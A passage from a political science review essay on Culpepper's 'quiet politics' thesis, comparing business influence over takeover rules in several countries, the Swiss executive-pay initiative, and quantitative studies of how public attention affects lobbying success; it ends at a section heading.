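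This late change to a technical clause fits the idea of quiet politics well, even though the takeover that prompted the law had been front-page news. Reporters could follow a fight between two companies much more easily than the wording of a clause on board powers.

But the final clause suited unions as well as managers. Employee representatives fill half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest German companies, and the union federation had wanted these boards to have a say over takeover defences. The German case alone therefore can't show whether managers won through their own influence or through an alliance with workers.

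### The Netherlands: managers win without the unions

The Dutch case helps to distinguish between these explanations. Dutch listed companies had some of the strongest takeover defences in Europe. Many could issue special shares to a friendly foundation, which would then outvote a hostile bidder. The Liberal Party (VVD) and organisations representing institutional investors, such as pension funds, wanted to weaken these defences. The VVD was in government from 1994 to 2006 but failed to open up the Dutch takeover market. Culpepper (2010), in *The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition*, attributes this failure to a well-organised managers' lobby that repeatedly defeated the reformers.

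The Peters Committee of 1997 shows how the lobby could use self-regulation. Like Britain's Cadbury Committee, it wrote a voluntary code for companies. A former chief executive chaired it, and its members came from the association of listed companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange. Unions were not represented. The committee made 40 recommendations, and Dutch companies essentially ignored them.

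Scholars of corporate finance treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation. In a passage quoted in the review *Quiet politics*, Culpepper argues instead that it worked for managers, because their highest priority was to keep their takeover defences and the defences survived.

The managers' success is more impressive because the pension funds, their best-organised opponents, had seats on the committee and still lost. But the managers only had to prevent change, which is easier than winning a majority for a specific new rule because prolonging the discussion can be enough.

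### Japan: from friendly shareholders to judges

Japanese companies had long protected themselves through cross-shareholding, in which banks and business partners owned one another's shares and did not sell to outsiders. This protection collapsed between 1996 and 2005. In *Managers, Bureaucrats, and Institutional Change in Japan* (2010), Culpepper describes how scholars disagreed about the effects. Some thought Western investors now had more power than Japanese managers, while others thought the managers were as secure as ever. He concludes that the important decisions had moved from private arrangements between companies to the courts.

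In early 2005 the Japanese internet company Livedoor bought a large stake in Nippon Broadcasting System, a radio broadcaster that was a major shareholder in Fuji Television. The broadcaster tried to give Fuji the right to buy enough new shares to outweigh Livedoor's stake, but the Tokyo courts blocked the plan. In May the economy and justice ministries published guidelines on which takeover defences were legitimate. Hundreds of companies then adopted "poison pills", which let other shareholders buy new shares on terms that dilute a hostile bidder's stake. In 2007 the Supreme Court allowed the condiment maker Bull-Dog Sauce to use such a measure against the American fund Steel Partners, after shareholders had approved it with more than 80% of the votes.

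Armour and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of British and American rules, with a separate enforcement role for the stock exchange. They stress that the legislature stayed out of the process, as in Britain and the United States. In their view, business groups often support rules made by officials, judges or private bodies because they want to avoid a law they would like less.

Japan fits Culpepper's argument less well than the other three countries. Banks that needed money after the financial crisis of the 1990s sold many of the friendly shareholdings that had protected companies from takeovers, though most managers had little reason to want this. Managers did get new defences, but unelected judges set the limits on their use.

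### What the comparison can rule out

| Country | What managers wanted | Who opposed them | Where the main decisions fell | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Freedom to buy other companies | Politicians who favoured economic patriotism | Private dealings between companies | Managers dismantled patient capital |
| Germany | Protection from bidders | The European Commission and shareholder groups | European and national parliaments | Boards can still defend themselves |
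| Netherlands | Protection from bidders | The VVD and institutional investors | Self-regulation and negotiations with the government | Strong defences survived |
| Japan | New defences to replace friendly shareholders | Hostile bidders and foreign investors | Ministry guidelines and courts | Companies may use defences within limits |

Culpepper uses this comparison to argue against two other explanations. One is that the governing party decided the rules. If it had, the VVD's 12 years in office should have opened the Dutch market, and French rules should have changed direction when power passed from the right to the left in 1997 and back in 2002. In Germany, the parties hardly disagreed. Schmid and Wahrenburg report that the government, the opposition parties, business organisations and unions all welcomed the defeat of the European directive.

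The other explanation involves coalitions. In *Political Power and Corporate Control* (2005), Peter Gourevitch and James Shinn argue that the rules depend on which two of three groups, owners, managers and workers, join forces against the third, and on whether a country's political institutions favour compromise. A pact between managers and workers, for example, would keep hostile bidders out. This describes Germany well, but Culpepper found that managers in the Netherlands won without such a pact. The French case is also a problem for the coalition view, because managers there changed the system by selling shares, which did not require a majority.

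However, voters mostly ignored takeover rules in all four countries, so the comparison can show that managers usually win on quiet issues, but not that they would have lost if voters had paid attention. Culpepper therefore turned to executive pay, an issue the public did follow.

Britain, which is not one of Culpepper's four cases, fits his argument less easily. A private body of market professionals wrote the British takeover code, with little involvement from parliament or voters. Yet the code lets shareholders decide on a bid and limits what managers can do to stop it. Armour and colleagues think the strength of British institutional investors is part of the reason. Low public attention therefore seems to favour whichever business interest is best organised, which in Britain was the investors.

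### Rival explanations

Callaghan and Höpner agree with Culpepper that party explains little about the 2001 vote in the European Parliament, but they give a different reason, which is that a common takeover market would have hurt some countries more than others. Companies long safe from bidders had low share prices and generous arrangements with workers, which made them attractive targets. Members of parliament from countries with such companies therefore had reason to defend their national economic model, whatever their general views on workers and shareholders.

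To test this, they fitted a statistical model to 520 of the votes. They scored each member's party from left to right and each member's country on how well it protected shareholders. Both mattered, but the two largest party groups split along national lines. In the model, a Socialist from a country with the weakest shareholder protection had a 2% chance of voting yes, and a Christian Democrat or conservative had a 6% chance. With the strongest protection, the chances were 91% and 97%. In 12 of the 15 member states, more than 80% of the centre-left and centre-right members voted the same way.

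This pattern doesn't show whether members were defending their country's economy or doing what its managers asked. In Germany both motives favoured the same position. France is more informative. Its companies had also relied on friendly shareholders for protection, but its managers had come to favour takeovers and its government supported the 2001 directive. The French case fits Culpepper's explanation better, although France later defended its double votes much as Callaghan and Höpner would expect.

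Gordon reads the German reversal as a move in a trade negotiation. France, Italy and Spain had kept "golden shares", which let a government block the takeover of a former state company. A protected French company could therefore buy a German one without risking a German takeover in return. Germany might have adopted its new defences to press its neighbours to open their markets too. Gordon accepts that lobbying by managers and unions also contributed. Later events weaken his explanation somewhat, because European judges struck down several golden shares in 2002 and 2003, yet Germany still left its boards free to fight bids when it implemented the final directive in 2006.

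Höpner and Jackson thought in 2001 that markets mattered more than politics. German banks now wanted to earn fees by advising bidders rather than protect old clients. From 2002, companies could also sell their stakes in one another without paying capital gains tax. Höpner and Jackson expected more takeovers like Mannesmann's because they thought parliament was unlikely to create strong barriers. A few followed, such as the purchase of the builder Hochtief by its Spanish rival ACS in 2011. But hostile takeovers were still rare in Germany when Culpepper wrote his book, and most large companies still had a dominant owner.

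John Cioffi and Höpner argued in *The Political Paradox of Finance Capitalism* (2006) that centre-left parties led the way in strengthening shareholders' rights, while conservatives often sided with managers. Schröder's Social Democrats fit this pattern when they abolished the tax that had held the old network of German shareholdings together. But the same government abandoned the neutrality rule for takeovers once managers and unions objected. Parties may therefore have shaped the wider reform of company law without controlling the neutrality rule, the clause that mattered most to managers.

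### When the public takes the managers' side

Takeover rules have changed since Culpepper's book, and in some places they now attract much more public attention. Armour and colleagues note that a foreign bid for a famous national company can draw public attention to business law. They expect the resulting reforms to go against the groups that normally dominate the subject. But many people would rather keep a well-known company in local hands, so public attention can also help its managers.

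France changed its takeover rules in 2014 with a law named after Florange, a town in Lorraine where the steel group ArcelorMittal had shut blast furnaces. François Hollande had visited the workers during the 2012 presidential campaign and promised a law against closing viable plants. The law made large companies look for a buyer before they closed a site. It also let boards resist a hostile bid without asking shareholders first. Shareholders who had held registered shares for at least two years got double votes, unless shareholders rejected double voting by a two-thirds majority.

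The law gave managers protection, but the public anger was about factory closures, and employers' organisations had opposed the law's main demands. The double votes also increased the influence of the state, which owned large stakes in several companies. In 2015, Renault's board asked shareholders to keep one vote per share, and the government bought more shares to defeat the proposal. This looks more like a government using a salient issue for its own purposes than managers getting their way.

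Japan moved in the opposite direction in August 2023, when the economy ministry issued guidelines telling boards to give sincere consideration to any serious offer, even an unwelcome one. The ministry wanted more takeovers because it hoped they would make companies more efficient. Few voters follow this subject, and the ministry developed the guidelines with a panel of experts, but the result made it harder for managers to resist unwanted bids.

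That could count against Culpepper, or it could mean that Japanese managers had begun to disagree, as French managers had in the 1990s. Some large companies wanted to make acquisitions themselves, and the electric motor maker Nidec had launched an unsolicited bid for the machine tool company Takisawa a month before the guidelines appeared. The guidelines also fit the view that officials can succeed on quiet issues when they have their own expertise. They are not binding, however. In 2025 the Canadian retailer Couche-Tard withdrew its offer for 7-Eleven's Japanese owner and complained that the company had refused to engage seriously.

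The Dutch law of 2021 is the best example of public attention helping managers. In February 2017 the American food company Kraft Heinz offered about $143 billion for Unilever, then an Anglo-Dutch company, and withdrew the offer within days. In March, less than a week before a general election, the American paint maker PPG made the first of several bids for its Dutch rival AkzoNobel. Ministers publicly opposed the sale of AkzoNobel, and the main employers' federation asked for a cooling-off period to give boards more time to respond to bids.

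The new government promised one in its coalition agreement that October. Since May 2021, the board of a Dutch listed company has been able to delay a vote on replacing its members for up to 250 days when it faces a hostile bid or pressure from activist shareholders. Institutional investors opposed the law, as they had opposed takeover defences in the 1990s. The VVD led the government that introduced the law, although it had spent years trying to weaken such defences.

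Dutch managers could count on public support when they wanted to keep a company Dutch, but not when they wanted a tax cut for its owners. The same coalition agreement promised to abolish the dividend tax, which Unilever and Shell had lobbied for. Critics called it a gift to foreign shareholders, and the government dropped the plan in October 2018, after Unilever cancelled its headquarters' move to Rotterdam.

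## Executive pay, where the public did pay attention

Culpepper chose executive pay as an issue that resembled takeover rules but attracted much more public attention. Both are matters of company law, and the same managers care about both and are represented by the same associations. But people who couldn't say what a board may do to stop a bidder often have a firm view on what a chief executive should earn. If managers' advantage depends on public inattention, they should do worse on pay, and according to the review *Quiet politics*, Culpepper concluded that they do.

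Pay is also a clearer test than issues that divide business. According to Culpepper, companies remain largely united in resisting pay regulation, as they do in supporting immigration and free trade.

Parties also have more to gain from attacking a chief executive's bonus than from taking a position on how companies should be governed, a subject that wins few votes. Culpepper notes that Social Democrats in the Netherlands, Sweden, France and Germany readily changed their positions on corporate governance.

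### How pay became a public matter

Vodafone's takeover of Mannesmann led to a pay scandal as well as a fight over takeover law. Mannesmann's supervisory board approved about $68 million in payments after the deal. Global Finance's *The View From Europe* reported that in December 2005 Germany's highest criminal court ordered a retrial of six people, including Josef Ackermann, the head of Deutsche Bank, over the payments. Parliament had passed a law that summer requiring listed companies to publish each executive's pay, unless shareholders voted by a three-quarters majority to keep it secret.

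France began requiring listed companies to disclose executives' pay in 2001. Project Syndicate's *Is the boss overpaid* describes how newspapers then had "a field day" with the bonuses, pensions, corporate jets and chauffeur-driven cars. In 2006 Noël Forgeard, joint head of the aerospace group EADS, had to resign. He had sold shares before the company announced a production delay that cut its share price by 26% overnight. Public attention usually faded between such episodes. The French case also shows that a rule can draw public attention to its own subject, because the disclosure law gave reporters new figures to print.

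The financial crisis brought pay back into the news. Governance Intelligence reported that by 2009 the French government was drafting limits on stock options and on bonuses at companies laying off staff. The Dutch government wanted to raise taxes on companies that gave departing executives large payoffs, and the German government proposed a minimum holding period for directors' stock options. Governments faced angry voters, but they had also just rescued banks with public money, so they had their own reason to care how bankers were paid.

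### The Swiss initiative against "rip-offs"

Switzerland is outside Culpepper's four-country study, and its decisive vote on executive pay came two years after his book, so he couldn't have fitted the theory to the result. The dispute began when the national airline, Swissair, went bankrupt in 2001. In Morgan and Ibsen's account, executive pay moved from quiet to noisy politics because of this collapse and revelations that managers had earned high pay even when their companies were obviously failing. The bankruptcy also nearly ruined a factory owned by the businessman Thomas Minder, according to MercoPress' *The Swiss are also annoyed* (2013).

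In October 2006 Minder launched a popular initiative "against rip-offs", often called the fat-cat initiative in English. It contained 24 demands, most of which strengthened shareholders' rights in listed Swiss companies:

- Shareholders would hold a binding vote each year on the total pay of the board and of top executives.
- They would elect each board member individually every year.
- Banks could no longer cast votes for clients whose shares they held, and pension funds would have to vote in their members' interest and disclose how they voted.
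- Companies could not pay "golden handshakes" to departing executives.
- Offenders would risk fines and up to three years in prison.

Minder had few political allies at first. The tabloid *Blick* promoted the initiative heavily, but in 2006 only a small Protestant party and one cantonal branch of the pro-business Free Democrats publicly backed it (Bernhard and Hirter 2025, *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*). He still submitted 114,260 valid signatures in February 2008, more than the 100,000 he needed.

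The government accepted the initiative's aims but thought its details would make Switzerland less attractive to companies. In December 2008 it proposed a milder law, with a binding vote on the board's pay but only an advisory vote on executives' pay. The main parties of the centre and right supported this, while Minder and the Social Democrats called it inadequate. Parliament debated the law until 2012, then agreed on a version much closer to the initiative, which would take effect if voters rejected the initiative itself. Managers would therefore lose some power over pay to shareholders whatever the result of the vote.

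#### The campaign

Economiesuisse, the main business federation, led the opposition. According to Carrier Management (2013), it warned that the rules would damage Swiss competitiveness and scare away talented managers. Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, the chairman of Nestlé, wrote that no company in its right mind would set up its headquarters in Switzerland under such rules. The opponents also spent far more on advertising than Minder's committee. Kübli (2019), in *Volk hat kein Verständnis für «Abzocke»*, explains that the committee placed its few advertisements mainly in thinly populated cantons, because an initiative needs a majority of cantons as well as of voters.

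The federation's campaign went badly. Around the new year the press revealed that a public relations agency working for the federation had hired students to post comments against the initiative under false names. It also commissioned a three-minute film, "Grounding 2026", from the director Michael Steiner, then decided not to show it because the scenes were too dramatic. On 15 February, 16 days before the vote, the public learned that the drug company Novartis planned to pay its departing chairman, Daniel Vasella, 72 million francs. He gave up the money within days, but the outrage helped Minder.

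On 3 March 2013, 67.9% of voters approved the initiative, and it won in every canton. Support was lowest in the low-tax cantons of Obwalden, Nidwalden and Zug, at 56 to 58%.

#### Why people voted yes

*Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 3. März 2013* (Milic and Vatter, 2013) draws on interviews held with 1,516 eligible voters in the 13 days after the vote. On average, respondents rated the initiative's importance to the country at 7.5 out of 10, compared with a norm of 6.5 for national votes from 2006 to 2012. Attention was high for a matter of company law, but not extraordinary. A planning law on the same ballot scored 7.1, and turnout was 46%, only slightly above average.

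Among those who voted, 74% found the decision easy. Much of the initiative's text was technical, but pay itself was an "easy" issue in Culpepper's sense. The initiative also won over voters who seldom agree, with support from 86% of Social Democrats and 72% of followers of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, whose national leadership had recommended a "no".

Warnings of economic damage are usually a main reason Swiss economic initiatives fail, but this time only a small minority believed them. Most voters still agreed that the state should not restrict companies too much, so managers lost on pay even though voters had not broadly turned against business.

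### How much managers lost

The new rules did not cap pay. The initiative mostly offered shareholders stronger rights, but only 3% of the people who voted yes mainly wanted those rights, while 45% objected mainly to the size of managers' pay. Whether pay would fall depended on investors, who might be content to pay a great deal for a manager they valued.

The government put the rules into force on 1 January 2014 through an ordinance (a regulation that parliament does not vote on). Companies now had to hold a binding vote on top managers' pay every year (*The Implementation of the Minder Initiative*, by the law firm Schellenberg Wittmer, 2013). Minder's committee complained that the penalties were mild and that executives could still receive signing-on bonuses and consulting contracts.

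Companies could also choose when to hold the vote on bonuses. Shareholders who vote after the year has ended know how the company performed, while those who vote beforehand approve a budget and let the board decide later how much of it to pay out. Dominique Biedermann, chairman of the shareholder group Ethos, called advance approval a "blank cheque" in Swissinfo's *Shareholders*. Ethos also complained that some companies presented shareholders with a bonus figure and mentioned only in the small print that it could rise.

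Later pay figures suggest a modest effect at most. The Swiss Times' *Swipra sees shareholder rights strengthened on the “Minder” anniversary* (2024) cites figures from Swipra, a corporate governance firm, showing that median pay for chief executives at the 100 largest listed companies fell 8%, from 2.4 million francs in 2013 to 2.2 million in 2023. At the companies that paid the most, the median change was a 2% rise. Swipra credits the initiative with curbing some excesses, but without a comparison group the figures can't show what managers would have earned had voters rejected it.

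American companies also changed the form of executive pay more than the amount when newspapers criticised it. *Public Opinion and Executive Compensation* (Kuhnen and Niessen, 2012) examines press coverage of chief executives' pay from 1992 to 2008, when stock options drew the most criticism. After more negative coverage, companies granted fewer options but raised salaries and other less contentious kinds of pay, and total pay did not change. These changes involved no new law, so they show the effect of bad publicity by itself.

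Swiss managers lost the vote and some formal control over their pay, but most kept roughly the same income. Economiesuisse, the federation that had fought for them, suffered more visibly. The Local's *Minder 'hit a nerve': Economiesuisse* (2013) reports that its director, Pascal Gentinetta, called the result a "statistical aberration" the next day. By August the federation had an interim director, and its *Die Schweizer Wirtschaft 2012/2013* (2013) was responding to journalists who asked whether anyone still needed the federation.

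### What case comparison can and cannot show

Takeovers and pay differ in more than how much public attention they get. People can easily form an opinion about a payment of 72 million francs, whereas a rule on board neutrality takes some explaining. Managers also have a personal interest in their own pay, so legislators have less reason to trust their advice on it, even when voters aren't paying attention. Both differences would reduce managers' influence over pay rules even if Culpepper were wrong about the effect of public attention.

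The Swiss result had causes besides public attention. GBH's *Swiss voters reject measure curbing executive pay* (2013) reported that in November 2013, after another large business campaign, 65.3% of voters rejected a proposal to cap executives' pay at 12 times that of a company's lowest-paid worker. The public was still attentive to executive pay, so the content of a proposal clearly matters too.

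A month before the March vote, the political scientist Laurent Bernhard (2013) offered another explanation in *Die Kampagne ist doch das Problem*. He argued that the business campaign had serious flaws that earlier campaigns on economic issues did not have. A better campaign might have narrowed the result but probably would not have reversed it. Swissinfo reported that polls before the vote consistently showed more than 60% in favour. In addition, 39% of voters told Milic and Vatter that they had known from the start how they would vote.

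Swiss law also let Minder force a national vote when almost no party supported him. In most democracies, he would have needed a party or a minister to take up his proposal. Public attention may therefore hurt business less where voters can't force a referendum, but we can't tell how much less from one case.

#### Power or agreement

Managers may have got their way on takeovers because few people minded. Hostile bids were rare, so voters may have seen no problem to solve and ignored the rules. The consequences of a takeover, such as job losses, are not especially hard to explain, and press coverage tends to rise after a big bid. If voters did not object to the rules, managers' success on takeovers is weaker evidence of power over the public.

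Culpepper's best answer is process tracing, the step-by-step reconstruction of each decision. This can identify opponents who wanted a different rule and lost, such as the Dutch pension funds, but it can't easily show what voters would have wanted if they had thought about the matter. Participants may also exaggerate or play down their own influence.

#### Measuring attention separately from the result

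Culpepper measured salience by newspaper coverage so that he wouldn't have to infer low salience from a business victory. Between 1996 and 2006, takeover rules made headlines less often than pension reform. The argument would be stronger if he had also used a second measure, such as opinion polls.

Culpepper's dispute with Morgan and Ibsen over where salience comes from affects this safeguard. If, as Culpepper maintains, voters characteristically care about pay, a researcher can label the issue noisy before any decision. If campaigners and scandals make it noisy, the researcher must measure salience again at each stage. The Swiss case favours repeated measurement, because the initiative had hardly any party support in 2006 and parliament made its largest concessions only years later. But the approaching vote might also explain those concessions, since legislators knew that Minder could easily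 beat a weak alternative.

#### A particular period, and a single "business"

Morgan and Ibsen point out that Culpepper's evidence comes mainly from the mid-2000s, when large parties on both left and right accepted free-market policies. The deference he observed may be partly due to that consensus. In his reply, Culpepper agreed that populist attacks on experts and elites had since weakened business associations. But he thought newer research on Ireland, Hungary and Denmark showed that quiet politics was "alive and well".

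He conceded more on the unity of business. His research had focused on business associations, and he now urged scholars to study how individual firms pursue their goals and compete with one another. Studying individual firms still leaves a difficulty in the pay cases, because managers and shareholders of the same company can want different things. The Swiss rules took a decision away from managers and gave it to shareholders.

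## Statistical studies across many issues

Culpepper reconstructed a handful of decisions in detail. Other political scientists have collected data on dozens or hundreds of issues to see whether business does worse on those that get the most attention. They can check whether his cases were typical, but they measure attention and success more roughly, and most can't tell whether attention caused the results.

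### When business is united

Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, found that united American businesses lost in Congress unless the public backed them. He studied lawmaking since the Second World War, using 2,364 positions taken over 40 years by the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for companies of all kinds. Businesses united on issues such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, which were also the issues that got the most media attention.

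This is plausibly because a rule that costs nearly every company money also affects many voters, as taxpayers, customers or neighbours of a factory. Reporters cover it, and voters learn enough to hold their representatives to account. A single industry usually wants something narrower, such as an exemption, which few voters hear about.

Smith and Culpepper agree that business needs public support on salient issues, but Smith's conclusion is more reassuring. If companies unite only over issues that voters follow, united businesses can rarely defeat the public. Dutch takeover rules united managers, but pension funds that owned shares in the same companies opposed the managers, so the case is not a counterexample to Smith's argument.

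Smith's finding also does not establish the cause. If attention and business unity rise together, the effect of attention is hard to separate from the effects of other features of broad issues, such as organised opposition from unions and environmental groups. Companies can also campaign for public support, so a victory with public backing may still reflect business power.

### Whether policy follows opinion

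Another approach compares policy with what voters want, without measuring lobbying. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, does this for 39 policies across the American states, on subjects including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. National polls reach too few people in small states, so Lax and Phillips estimated how different kinds of people answered and weighted the estimates by how many of each kind lived in each state. They called a policy congruent if it matched the view of the majority in that state.

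Lax and Phillips found that policies matched majority opinion only about half the time, no better than chance, though they matched more often on salient issues. But the study compared different issues with one another, and abortion differs from a licensing rule in much more than the attention it gets. Many of the policies also had little to do with business, so the result is better evidence that voters gain from salience than that companies lose from it.

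A follow-up, *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018), took account of past policy on seven prominent health and immigration issues. Policy had come to match majority opinion somewhat more often, and states were more likely to switch to the majority's position when the majority was large. This fits the idea that attention helps voters most when they agree.

Even on prominent issues, voters often don't get what they want. Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* (2010) examined ten high-profile issues in all 50 states and found that policy followed the majority 59% of the time, only nine percentage points better than random choice. Matsusaka (2024) examined 4,094 votes by individual legislators on 32 laws, from nine states where citizens can force a referendum on a new law. Legislators sided with the majority in their district 66% of the time, so they could defy local opinion fairly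 often even where voters had the means to overrule them.

A student thesis by Persano found that, between 2018 and 2022, several technical policies that drew little public attention matched majority opinion better than prominent moral policies did. But Persano counted the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, as one of the policies that drew little attention, even though the parties had fought over it for years. The finding therefore depends heavily on how one sorts the issues.

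#### What Gilens and Page tested

The best-known study of this kind seems to contradict Culpepper. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 proposed policy changes from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each within four years. They compared how well the views of middle-income people, affluent people, and major interest groups predicted adoption. The views of middle-income people had almost no effect once the study controlled for those of the other two groups.

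But Gilens and Page did not measure how much attention each proposal received. They estimated the public's average influence across all the proposals, which would look close to zero even if voters decided one issue in ten and had no say on the rest. Testing Culpepper's thesis would require estimating the public's influence separately for salient and obscure proposals.

Their sample also misses the quietest issues, because it includes only proposals that a pollster thought worth asking about. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually wanted the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose views mattered. On most proposals where the affluent got their way, middle-income people did too, though perhaps through what Barry would call luck.

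### Winners and losers in the European Union

In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) measured lobbying success directly. They interviewed European Commission officials about 70 laws that the Commission had proposed between 2008 and 2010. The officials identified 112 points of dispute and, for each one, placed everyone involved on a scale from 0 to 100. This gave 1,043 positions of companies, associations and other groups, 651 of them from business.

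Their measure of success compares the final law with the fallback that would have applied without it. If a group's ideal rule is x, the fallback is r and the outcome is o, then

success = |x − r| − |x − o|

The first term is the group's distance from the fallback, and the second is its distance from the outcome. In a dispute over tyre noise, the car and tyre makers wanted to keep the existing limits, so x and r were both 0. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limits, at 100, and the outcome was about 75. The manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75, and the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75.

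| Average success | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All issues | −2 | 25 |
| Little conflict between groups | 10 | 16 |
| Much conflict between groups | −9 | 28 |
| European Parliament only consulted | 24 | 14 |
| European Parliament shares the decision | −3 | 31 |

Overall, 39% of business groups gained from the new laws and 44% lost, compared with 65% and 12% of citizen groups. Part of the gap arises because business was often defending the existing rules. A group that already has its ideal rule can't score above zero, and 36% of the business groups were in that position. But the findings held when Dür and colleagues left out every such group.

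Business did better when fewer groups opposed it and when the parliament had little say. Both results fit Culpepper's account, in which managers do best in small circles of officials and experts. But conflict between groups is different from public attention, since lobbyists can fight bitterly over a chemical standard that few voters have heard of.

Dür and colleagues also counted reports on each proposal in five newspapers and found no relation between coverage and success. This does not rule out the thesis, because they tested only whether groups of all kinds did better or worse on proposals that got more coverage. If coverage hurt business and helped its opponents, the two effects would partly cancel out. They let the effects of conflict and of the parliament's role differ between business and other groups, but not the effect of coverage. The sample also includes few obscure proposals,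 since nearly all had appeared in at least two of the five newspapers.

Unity did not help business in these data either. With other factors held constant, business scored 29 points lower than citizen groups where companies largely agreed, and 21 points lower where they were divided. The difference between the two figures could easily be chance, but the results don't support the common view that a united business community is especially hard to beat, and they fit Smith's finding. A later book by the same three researchers, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, describes business as no more influential than other interests, a milder conclusion than the article's.

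#### Public support and money

If attention makes politicians listen to voters, groups with popular aims should do well on salient issues. *With a Little Help from the People* (Rasmussen, Mäder and Reher, 2018) compared public opinion, lobbying positions and outcomes on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. Groups were more successful when the public agreed with them, though how much more depended on how many others were lobbying on the issue. Public support made no difference for business groups.

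That conflicts with Smith, who found that business needed public support. Differences between the samples may explain some of the disagreement. Smith's finding concerns big national issues that united companies, whereas Rasmussen and colleagues took their issues from opinion surveys, and pollsters also ask about things that voters rarely think about. Rasmussen and colleagues also identified lobbyists through news reports, so they missed any company that got what it wanted without appearing in the press.

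*Influence, affluence and media salience* (Stevens and De Bruycker, 2020) examines salience more directly and finds that wealthy lobby groups had more influence over EU policy, but only on issues that got little news coverage. Stevens argued in a summary for a general audience, *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media* (2020), that media attention can offset the political advantage of money. The finding is evidence about resources more than about business as such, because some citizen groups are rich and some trade associations are poor.

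*The people versus the money* (2024) covers 41 EU issues and measures a group's influence by the share of surveyed lobbyists who named it as influential. The predicted share was 10% for a group with one employee in Brussels and 25% for a group with 50. But extra staff helped only if at least half the public shared the group's position, and popularity helped only groups with more than about 20 staff. On this evidence, a rich group with an unpopular aim gains little from hiring more lobbyists.

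Business groups were no more influential than civil society groups in that study, and news coverage of an issue had no effect on groups' scores. Like Dür and colleagues' newspaper count, this result is for groups in general, so coverage may still have shifted influence from some groups to others. The lobbyists' opinions may also reflect who was most visible, and fewer than a third of those contacted replied.

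#### Getting an issue onto the agenda

All these studies begin with issues already under discussion. If business is good at stopping proposals before anyone writes them down, it will look weaker in them than it is. Stevens, in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* (2025), looked at this earlier stage for 56 EU issues, using 185 interviews with officials and lobbyists and 818 news articles. He measured influence both by whether the agenda matched what groups wanted and by whether the groups thought they had been influential.

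Citizen groups had more influence than business groups, but only if they got media attention. Business groups had less influence when they appeared in the media. Stevens attributes the citizen groups' success to their knowledge of what the public wants, which matters more at this stage than technical expertise. *Information, politicization, and reputation* (Stevens and Willems 2024), which used data on 158 groups and 65 issues, had similarly found an advantage for groups that stressed how much support they had.

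This is the closest match to Culpepper's thesis in the recent European work, and Stevens describes business as preferring "quiet politics". However, he measured the attention that each group received, and groups have some control over that, since a company that is getting its way has no reason to seek press coverage.

### Why losses could cluster on salient issues

Public campaigns are expensive and risky, so a business that can settle a matter privately with a minister will usually do so. It goes public mostly after private lobbying has failed, when it is already likely to lose. Researchers call this a selection problem, because the issues that reach the news differ from the others before voters hear about them.

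Suppose an industry wants 100 favourable rules. Officials quietly grant 80 of them. The other 20 have determined opponents inside the government, so the industry buys advertisements, newspapers cover the dispute, and the industry loses 15 of the 20. A researcher would find that business won 100% of the quiet issues and 25% of the publicized ones, even if attention had no effect and the industry would have lost the same 15 without any coverage.

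Opponents' choices about what to publicise can add to this bias or reduce it. Citizen groups sometimes go public out of desperation, and their defeats make attention look useless. *Policy Influence*, a study of rule-making by US federal agencies, found little evidence that public pressure campaigns directly made lobbying coalitions more successful, possibly because groups don't choose at random when to campaign. Coalitions did succeed more often when they got more members of Congress involved, and members were more likely to get involved when groups had mobilised the public.

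Researchers can reduce the problem by accounting for how strong each side was at the start. Dür and colleagues did this in part by controlling for the distance between each group's position and the Commission's. If business had lost an earlier private round, the Commission's proposal should already have been far from what business wanted. Business still did worse than citizen groups that were equally far from the Commission. Earlier defeats are therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, though this doesn't show the effect of public attention.

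It also helps to follow the same issue as attention rises and falls, or to sample proposals regardless of publicity. The best remedy is to study changes in attention whose causes are unrelated to the issue. Experimenters can create such changes by randomly choosing who gets information, and news events sometimes create them by chance.

### Votes cast while the news is elsewhere

Research on campaign donations in the US Congress shows why such accidents are useful. Witko (2006), in *PACs, issue context, and congressional decisionmaking*, studied 20 legislative proposals and donations from political action committees (PACs), through which companies, unions and other groups fund candidates. Donations appeared to influence members' votes on proposals that were neither visible nor ideological. On visible or ideological proposals, donations were more likely to influence how much members took part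 in committee work.

A legislator who can't safely change a vote that constituents are watching can still help a donor by shaping the bill's text in committee. Public attention may therefore protect the final vote better than it protects the details of a law. But 20 proposals is a small sample, and a proposal's content can affect its news coverage, the donations and the votes. A dull bill, for example, may attract few reporters and also give legislators few reasons of their own to resist a donor.

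Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, avoided this problem by studying votes held around major US natural disasters, accidents, terrorist attacks and mass shootings. These events push political stories out of the news regardless of what Congress is voting on. On 17 June 2015, for example, a gunman killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The next day, while reporters were covering the shooting, the House of Representatives voted to repeal a tax on medical devices. Balles and colleagues excluded bills related to the event itself, such as an immigration bill after a terrorist attack.

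They analysed 666 House votes from 2005 to 2018, which gave them 217,181 decisions by individual representatives. For each decision, they estimated what the representative's constituents wanted and how much money the representative had recently received from groups that wanted the opposite. Representatives voted with their constituents 74% of the time. Each $10,000 from opposing groups changed the chance of doing so as follows:

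- on an ordinary day, it fell by 7.4 percentage points
- on a day when a disaster dominated the news, it fell by 18.7 percentage points

The link between money and votes against constituents was thus about two and a half times as strong when other events dominated the news. Money from groups that agreed with the constituents made no more difference than usual, which fits the theory, because a representative has nothing to hide when donors and voters want the same thing. The effect of distraction was clearest where constituents strongly agreed. Where they were almost evenly split, Balles and colleagues could not rule out that distraction had no effect.

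In separate research, Ethan Kaplan and his co-authors also found that donors had more influence on House votes after natural disasters, but they did not check whether donors and constituents disagreed.

#### How far the disaster results reach

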